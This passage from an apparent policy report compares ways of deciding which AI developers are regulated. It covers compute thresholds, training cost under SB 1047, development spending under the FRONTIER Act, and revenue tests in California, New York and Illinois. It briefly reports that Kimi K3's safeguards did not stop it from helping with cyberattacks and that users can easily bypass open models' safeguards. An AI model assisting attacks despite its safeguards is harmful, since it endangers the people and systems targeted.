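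It is also unclear what drives the trend. Epoch thinks that better data, including text written by other models, may account for most of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs: the move to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, developers with small budgets gain less from it than the averages suggest, and the compute needed for an existing capability may fall more slowly than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, so they are weak evidence that thresholds will last.

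*The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes what would happen if the trend continued. Regulators would first have to lower the threshold, and dangerous training runs would then move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such a run, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

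Regulators could try to correct for the trend by measuring "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Heim and Koessler advise against it. Nobody has agreed on which performance measure to use for the correction, developers can calculate the result reliably only after training, and checking it could expose trade secrets. A trigger based on effective compute would therefore lose most of the advantages of using training compute.

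Algorithmic progress also weakens the premise that developers can't escape the law without building a weaker model. Heim and Koessler's claim holds for a fixed method, and they regard better methods as "natural progress" rather than circumvention. That distinction matters for judging whether a company acted in bad faith, but the equally capable model is below the threshold either way. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* goes further and argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small for most of them, because a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in chips alone at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental prices, which is already a strong reason to save compute. For a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26, however, the law could easily be what persuades it to stay below the threshold.

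### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation also breaks the link between compute and capability, but it mainly helps developers who are behind, since somebody must already have built a stronger model to distill from. Better training methods make everyone's compute go further, including that of the leading companies.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed to match the original model across a broad range of tasks by several times, but not enough for a company to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

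One reason is that copies get worse as they get smaller. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into a model with 32 billion, the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell only from 79.8 to 72.6 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. This smallest copy lost less on MATH, an easier set of problems, where it scored 83.9 percent against R1's 97.3, than on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the score fell from 71.5 to 33.8 percent.

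Epoch notes that the savings are much larger for a developer who wants only a narrow capability. This matters for a law about catastrophic risk, because someone who wants a model for one kind of attack doesn't need it to be good at everything else. The reassuring estimate for broad capability may therefore not apply to the case that worries legislators most.

Distillation also requires little data. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Frontier companies could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves or limiting them to chosen customers.

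### Computation after training

A model also uses compute each time it answers a query, a process called inference. Using more compute at this stage often improves the answers, because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies or produce many candidate answers from which the user can select the best. The same model can therefore range from mediocre to formidable depending on how much inference compute it uses, even though its training compute is fixed.

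Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites a 2023 estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to remain incremental and not let a model skip whole generations, so they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

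Heim and Koessler wrote before companies began to sell reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer did on at least some benchmarks. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. That advice is now out of date. Epoch reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 by starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training. The EU and the American states were right to include those stages in their compute totals.

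In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes in the EU AI Act, the revoked Biden order and the UK's non-binding code of practice bases any duty on inference compute. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois likewise count only training compute. A developer that is already covered has duties after release, such as reporting incidents, but no amount of inference compute brings an uncovered model within the law. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. That hundredfold reduction is much larger than the 2023 estimate, and Ansari does not derive it from an experiment.

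Heavy inference makes each answer expensive, which limits how many people can use a small model this way. The expense is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only a few very good answers.

Inference can't simply be added to the count, because a developer can't know before training how much computation its customers will use. Ansari instead lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while people use them, such as checking a model's written reasoning. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. None is adequate against a highly capable state that operates its own models, and measures that depend on a cloud provider do little about a model on somebody's own computer. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models to look at first.

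### Specialized models and other sources of harm

More generally capable models are not always more dangerous, and some worrying models have little general capability. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that specialized biological tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. A similar tool could in principle help someone design a pathogen even though its training compute was far below any threshold meant for chatbots.

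The Biden order tried to address this with a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that by mid-2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded this threshold by a factor of six and many others were within a factor of ten of it, yet they did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Developers could also easily avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Two existing models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, could already work with such sequences without having been trained mainly on them.

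Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological AI tools. Data quality matters more for these tools than for language models, and researchers have not established good scaling laws for them. So many groups can afford the necessary compute that a regulator might also struggle to supervise them all. Lowering the threshold would therefore cover many harmless models and might still miss the dangerous ones. The state laws cover only foundation models, so they don't apply to a tool built purely for protein design, however much compute it took to train.

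Compute can also overstate danger. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Each additional language tends to raise the compute a model needs, so a developer that wants to serve many countries may cross the threshold before the developer of an equally capable English-only model.

### Who gets there first

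*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published in the AI newsletter Transformer in the month after Newsom's veto, defends thresholds while accepting that small models sometimes beat large ones. It argues that thresholds are meant to catch capabilities that no model yet has, such as real help for an amateur who wants to build a biological weapon. These will probably appear first in the largest training runs, because that is where the leading companies spend their money. A regulator can have those models tested, which gives experts a chance to study the danger before a cheaper model has the same ability. Without a threshold, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly lack such capabilities.

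Most of the evidence against compute is compatible with this reply. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, and a company with more chips can usually apply a new training method on a larger scale. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch also doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute could catch up by inventing better methods or reproducing their rivals' methods, because experiments themselves take a lot of compute, the richest companies can pay more for researchers, and ideas also flow from small laboratories to large ones. Epoch concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

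However, that conclusion is about a company's compute, while the statutes measure the compute used to train a model. The most capable model does not have to come from the largest training run. GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, and it scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. A company can use the rest of its compute for experiments, data and smaller runs, which may not count toward the total for the model it sells. Epoch expected OpenAI to increase training compute again with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may be an exception, but it shows that a threshold set close to the largest runs can miss the best model of its time. A lower threshold, such as the EU's, is less likely to miss such models.

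How much time regulators get depends on how long models trained with less compute take to match frontier models. Nobody measures this lag directly, but several groups compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is a reasonable substitute because the leading open models have also used much less compute. Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

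The best figures on a specific danger come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lag may be longer for the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model the two institutes tested in July 2026, performed well below the leading models at developing working exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the gap, which would fit the finding that copies lose some abilities more than others. But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its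 safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Cheaper models match the frontier after a delay, as defenders of compute thresholds say, but the delay is only a few months. A developer can run tests in that time and warn the companies whose software is at risk, but an annual audit like the one Illinois requires may come after the cheaper model is released. The cheaper model may also never trigger any duties of its own unless a regulator can designate it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would not have triggered any under either the 10^25 or the 10^26 threshold. Open models are also harder to control after release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that users can easily bypass these models' safeguards and that cyber defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

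## Training cost and development spending

Compute has a price, so a legislature can also set its threshold in dollars, based on either training cost or development spending. People often confuse the two. Training cost is what a company spends to produce one model. Development spending is everything the company spends on building AI over some period, including salaries, failed experiments and models it never releases.

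Training cost and development spending can differ widely. DeepSeek stated in its December 2024 technical report that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The report noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators repeated the figure as the cost of catching up with American laboratories. The Michigan bill has a cost test at each level, and V3 would have slightly exceeded the bill's $5 million threshold for a single model.

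### California's $100 million test

The best-known training-cost test comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and ensure it could shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage.

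The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the cost condition was a late amendment. Critics had complained that as computing got cheaper, 10^26 operations would come within reach of companies far from the frontier.

Developers were to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what they actually paid. A company with its own data center would therefore have reached about the same figure as one that rented, and free computing time would not have lowered it. Developers could have calculated the cost before training, and later price changes would not have affected it. The calculation included only computing and excluded engineers' salaries and the price of data.

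Cloud companies charge different prices for different chips and contract lengths, and the bill did not specify which prices to average. It accepted any figure "reasonably assessed by the developer". If a company trained on chips it had designed itself and nobody rented those chips out, it would have had no market price to look up.

### From operations to dollars

The cost of a training run depends on three numbers:

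Cost = C / (E × 3,600) × p

Here C is the training compute, E the number of useful operations one chip performs per second, and p the price of a chip-hour. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40 percent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For California's threshold this gives:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The assumed speed is realistic, since DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second on a similar chip. Changing the speed and the price gives these costs for 10^26 operations:

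| Useful operations per second per chip | Chip-hours | At $1 | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | 93 million | $93 million | $139 million | $185 million | $278 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $69 million | $104 million | $139 million | $208 million |
| 5 × 10^14 | 56 million | $56 million | $83 million | $111 million | $167 million |

At $2 an hour, the $100 million test makes no difference because every model above the compute threshold passes it. At the middle speed, the test starts to matter once the price falls below $1.44 an hour. At $1 an hour, a developer would need 1.44 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so the dollar test works like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper.

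In the $1.50 column, two developers use the same number of operations and pay the same hourly price, but the one that runs its chips less efficiently spends $139 million and the other $83 million. If cost depends on the hours actually used, the law covers only the less efficient developer, although the two models may be equally capable. SB 1047 did not make clear whether cost meant actual hours or the hours that a typical developer would need.

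SB 1047's test for fine-tuning required at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. At the middle speed and $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $42 million, so the price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour before the dollar condition could exclude a model that met the compute condition. The dollar condition was easier to meet because it was set at 10 percent of the main threshold's dollar figure, while the compute condition was set at 30 percent of the main compute figure.

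The $10 million figure caused more trouble in the definition of a "covered model derivative", a modified copy to which some of the bill's duties also applied. Read literally, the definition covered a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. If someone had spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, this clause wouldn't have covered the resulting copy. This was probably a drafting error, because the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for unsafe modifications.

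A dollar threshold also stops tracking capability sooner than a compute threshold does. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the conservative estimate in the previous section, and the price of an operation falls by a third over two years. A capability that costs $100 million today would then cost about $7 million in two years. A legislature would have to lower its threshold to keep covering that capability, but SB 1047 would have raised the threshold every year with consumer prices.

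### Newsom's objection

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

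Defenders of the bill, including in the Transformer essay discussed in the previous section, replied that new dangers will probably appear first in the most expensive training runs. This addresses the objection for general-purpose models, but not for a specialized biological tool built without an expensive run.

It is also hard to see what policy follows from the objection. If small models are the concern, the remedy is a lower threshold or a different metric, but either would have covered more of the startups that Newsom wanted to protect. The $100 million test existed because other critics thought the bill might cover too much. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold, added no lower one for specialized models and replaced the cost test with a revenue test.

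### The case for regulating the company

A law that uses training compute or training cost as its trigger must define where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by placing duties on the company. They point out that developers now constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models, so a duty to publish a report on each "new" model leads to arguments about what counts as new. A law aimed at companies could require disclosures at regular intervals and whenever the company makes a decision likely to add major capabilities.

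They also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Hundreds of small models working together may be no safer than one large model, even though each took less compute to train.

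Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring against new kinds of attack. American law regulates drugs product by product, and a pill usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison with banks works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, which is closer to a pill because its developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies.

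Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending must go toward broadly trained models with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human reasoning or adaptability. They also mention variants that use a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. As a sensible intermediate step, they describe a hybrid in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than $100 million of compute, brings the whole company under the law.

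Proponents of a spending trigger expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. A high enough threshold also exempts startups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies that proponents consider to be at the frontier. Counting planned spending means the law can cover a company before it spends the money, although a company can alter its plans more easily than its records of past spending.

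Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a company could split its research budget among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. They reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a shell company and hold its owners responsible, bankruptcy courts can treat related companies as one, and labor and banking law have their own tests for common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a suspicious reorganization would also be easy to notice. Their reply is convincing about deliberate splitting, but it doesn't help with honest disagreements about which expenses count as AI development.

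The other objection is that a spending trigger misses dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. The July 2025 paper largely concedes this. It says that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. For the remaining risk, it says "we do not have any very good answer" and recommends heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The concession weakens the case for a spending trigger more now than it did then, because cheaper open models have since come within a few months of the best closed ones on several measures.

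### The spending tiers in the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid. It applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer's revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months then determine how many duties it has.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
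|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports on new models; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public safety framework, annual audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

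The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts paid or incurred that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the company records them in its accounts or tax returns. If a developer buys $3 billion of chips for training, the whole amount counts at once. If the developer expects the chips to last five years, its accounts would normally spread the cost at $600 million a year, and the total recorded there would not pass $1 billion until the second year.

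A company recalculates its total, including its affiliates' spending, on the first day of each month. The threshold for the large tier averages $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and the threshold for the very large tier averages $3.3 billion. A startup that spends $100 million, $300 million and $700 million in three successive years reaches the large tier with a total of $1.1 billion, although it never spends $1 billion in any one year. The rolling window also removes the advantage of delaying a purchase from December to January. However, a company that quickly spends $1.2 billion and then stops could remain in the tier for almost three years.

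The window can also let a new company finish a model before the heavier duties begin. A company that spends $150 million a month passes $1 billion in the seventh month and qualifies at the start of the eighth. It then has 90 days to publish its safety framework, or longer if the act is less than a year old, so it may not publish until about ten months after it began spending.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as "keyed to" development spending, but each also has a revenue condition. A laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. One that spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would be classed as a large developer, but not as a very large developer. The gap for laboratories with little revenue is fairly narrow, because the revenue condition for large developers is $50 million over three years. That is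 less than $17 million a year, which almost any laboratory with a serious product would earn.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, had not formally joined the new one. The figures and definitions here come from the July version.

### What counts as spending

SB 1047 put a price on the computing behind one model, while the FRONTIER Act adds up a company's expenses, so they treat the same costs differently:

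| Item | Training cost under SB 1047 | Development spending under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the company's own chips | Counts at cloud prices | Counts at what the company paid, for the share used in development |
| Free compute from an outside investor | Counts at cloud prices | Unclear, possibly nothing |
| Research experiments | Apparently not | Yes |
| Researchers' salaries | No | Yes |
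| Safety testing | No | Yes |
| Running the model for customers | No | No, unless it also serves development |

Shared infrastructure is the hardest item to settle. The bill counts only spending "attributable" to development, but it gives no method for dividing the cost of data centers that companies use both to train models and to run them for customers. Suppose a company has spent $24 billion on data centers over three years and used 40 percent of the chip-hours for development. Its development spending on them is $9.6 billion, just below the top tier. If the company also reserves a tenth of its capacity for training runs and leaves it idle between them, an accountant could reasonably include that share, for a total of $12 billion. SB 1047 avoided this problem because it counted only the computing that went into one model.

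Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate development costs from serving costs. During training, the model generates huge numbers of answers for the developer to score, which uses the same kind of computing as answering customers. If the developer later trains on customers' conversations, part of the cost of serving those customers could also count as development.

A threshold based on payments can miss computing that a laboratory gets for free. A cloud company might give a laboratory $2 billion of computing time while owning 20 percent of its shares. The laboratory has paid nothing, and the cloud company's costs don't count toward the laboratory's total unless the two are affiliates, which depends on control. If the laboratory gave shares in return, a regulator could argue that it paid with them. The same problem arises when a government lets a laboratory use a public supercomputer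 for free. Valuing donated computing at market prices, as SB 1047 did, would solve most of this.

The bill defines affiliates as entities that control each other, or are under common control, "through an intermediary". Statutes more commonly cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but a company could still argue that its parent's revenue and spending don't count. Congress could easily prevent that argument by rewording the definition.

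The bill counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence. A carmaker's work on driver assistance or a bank's fraud detection would count if the company or an affiliate also trained a frontier model. This could push a diversified company into a higher tier than a specialized laboratory that does the same frontier work. The narrower definition in Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this, but the company and the regulator would then have to agree on which projects aim at human-level reasoning.

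Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a developer just below it could delay safety tests to avoid crossing it. Excluding those costs would instead tempt developers to label ordinary engineering as safety work. Both effects are probably small, because the amount at stake near the threshold is a small part of the whole budget.

### Checking the figure, and what it misses

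Companies keep detailed records of spending for their investors and tax authorities, so outsiders have more evidence of spending than of training compute. But those records rarely follow the bill's categories. A listed company publishes its total research spending but does not have to report AI separately, and a private laboratory may publish nothing.

The FRONTIER Act does little to fill the gap. A large developer must register with an Under Secretary of Commerce and provide names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its spending, revenue or compute. Annual auditors check whether the company follows its own safety framework, not whether it belongs in a higher tier. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, though a developer that also failed to publish a framework could owe up to $1 million a day. The public list of registered companies would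 at least let competitors and journalists notice which companies are missing.

Enforcement would depend on a new office, which *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, predicts will be unprepared and underpowered. A small office could still identify a company that spends several billion dollars, because chip orders and fundraising on that scale attract attention. Proving that a company reporting $9.6 billion had spent $10.4 billion would be much harder.

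As a guide to risk, development spending has the advantage of including the experiments, data and smaller runs that the compute or cost figure for a single model can leave out. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, but a trigger based only on spending could have covered OpenAI anyway. The FRONTIER Act loses much of this advantage because it also requires a model above 10^26 operations. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if it kept every model below that threshold.

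A trigger based only on spending would close that gap but would still miss developers that catch up cheaply. A laboratory that learns from others' published research, distills a stronger model and pays lower salaries can reach a given capability for much less than the first company to reach it. A small budget may mean that the laboratory can't afford an annual audit, but it is weak evidence of what its model can do.

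## Company revenue

Revenue is the money a company takes in from customers before subtracting costs. California, New York and Illinois use it, rather than development spending, to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

### California's two levels

SB 53's revenue test separates frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, from large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The act's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives the two levels these duties:

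| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Also none about following its own safety framework |
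| Safety staff who raise concerns | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Civil penalties | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows that the lower level is weaker than it first appears. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue breaks the law if it conceals a critical incident, but it faces no fine under SB 53. Its main legal risk under the act is a lawsuit from safety staff it has punished for reporting a danger.

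### How $100 million became $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations counted as a "large developer" and had the full set of duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing, reports that the bill's author agreed to add a second condition of $100 million in annual gross revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in its own transparency proposal nine days earlier.

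The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the California Report's doubts about relying on compute, although the report also warned against tests of company size. The amendments also removed a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", which, if correct, would have made the revenue test unnecessary.

In the July version, both conditions had to hold, so a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties. It also did not count affiliates' revenue, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by booking its sales through a sister company.

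By September the legislature had closed that loophole, raised the figure to $500 million and created the lower level. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a second analysis for a hearing on September 11, listed the higher figure among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". A developer with $300 million in revenue now had basic duties instead of full ones, but a developer with $50 million, which previously had no duties, also had basic ones.

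The higher figure did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, which wrote that the amended bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is far below the compute threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, so the bill would not have covered that model even without the revenue test. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

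### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York's legislators first chose a test based on spending, not revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, placed its duties on "large developers", defined as companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

Under that bill, an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, so anyone who trained one was automatically a large developer. A developer's total spending mattered only for distilled models, which counted as frontier models once their computing cost passed $5 million. A startup whose only frontier model was a distilled one costing $6 million would have had no duties.

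When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $150 million on a training run but had no revenue would have had full duties under the first version, but has only basic duties under the amended one. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. As in California, civil penalties apply only to large developers (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Large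 developers must also disclose their main owners and share the cost of running the scheme.

The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same revenue definition in SB 315, which also counts affiliates' revenue. Crossing the threshold costs a company more in Illinois because SB 315 requires an annual outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in the other two states.

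Representatives Obernolte and Trahan kept the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2. They also required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, to count as a frontier developer.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
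|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for basic duties | None | None | None | More than $50 million |
| Revenue needed for heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Every six months, after a first one within a year |
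| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The floor would have had a larger effect than its size suggests, because the draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the draft with the state laws, this clause would affect the three frontier laws most. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the draft and would probably have lost its basic duties under state law. The sponsors dropped the floor for basic duties when they wrote the FRONTIER Act, which uses a $50 million figure only for its middle tier.

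### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm a16z made the fullest argument for a revenue test shortly before California adopted one. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) bases the argument on companies' ability to comply. A company with large sales can hire lawyers and accountants, but a startup that has raised $100 million may have to spend nearly all of it on computing to keep up with its rivals. Its spending therefore reflects the expense of competing and is a poor measure of what it can afford.

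Appenzeller and Perault also argue that nobody can say with confidence what a model cost, because several companies often contribute to it. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million training, the cost of the resulting model could be counted as either $10 million or $50 million. In the extreme case, a model that DeepSeek distilled from Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000 but that all the research behind it by both companies cost nearly $1 billion. A revenue test avoids this problem because it counts a company's own sales, regardless of who contributed to the product.

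They also argue that revenue is a traditional way to regulate software, that it bases duties on "actual market success, not mathematical abstraction", and that it is easier to administer than the alternatives. They concede that a low threshold would still catch startups, and that even substantial revenue can mislead when a company has to spend heavily on training.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in startups, so a rule that exempts startups protects its investments. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the interest shows in the thresholds Appenzeller and Perault discuss. They reasonably reject a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado as too low. The possible models they point to are a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a congressional bill on online platforms with a $550 billion threshold. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October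 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Neither company alone would have reached the Texas threshold then, so a law that used it would have exempted both.

Appenzeller and Perault also criticize compute and cost thresholds for measuring inputs instead of harm. Revenue doesn't measure harm either. Someone who uses a model to design a weapon may pay the developer $20 a month, or nothing if the model is open.

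One argument for using revenue as the trigger is that outside accountants already check it. Listed companies publish audited figures every year, and investors often demand audited accounts from private companies. Nobody audits training compute in the same way. An attorney general who suspected that a company had misreported its tier could ask for its accounts and compare them with its tax returns, though SB 53 doesn't require companies to file their revenue with the state.

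Such a check would hardly be necessary for the leading laboratories, because no accounting dispute could move them below California's annual threshold of $500 million. On Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning 200 times that amount, or $500 million in less than two days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law applied to about five to eight companies, including these two, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

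For a company near the threshold, even audited revenue can depend on how its contracts are written. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's model through a cloud company, which keeps 20 percent. If the laboratory is legally the seller, it reports revenue of $600 million and treats the cloud company's share as a cost. If the cloud company is the seller, the laboratory reports $480 million and stays in the lower tier. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so a company could structure its contracts to stay below the threshold. The law also does not specify whether sales between affiliates count twice in a group's total revenue.

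The argument that a revenue threshold spares companies that can't afford to comply is weaker when the law also has a compute threshold. A company that has spent roughly $140 million on one training run can probably afford to pay a few people to write a safety framework, even if its revenue is low. The argument will become stronger as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies can cross the compute threshold.

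### Companies in the wrong tier

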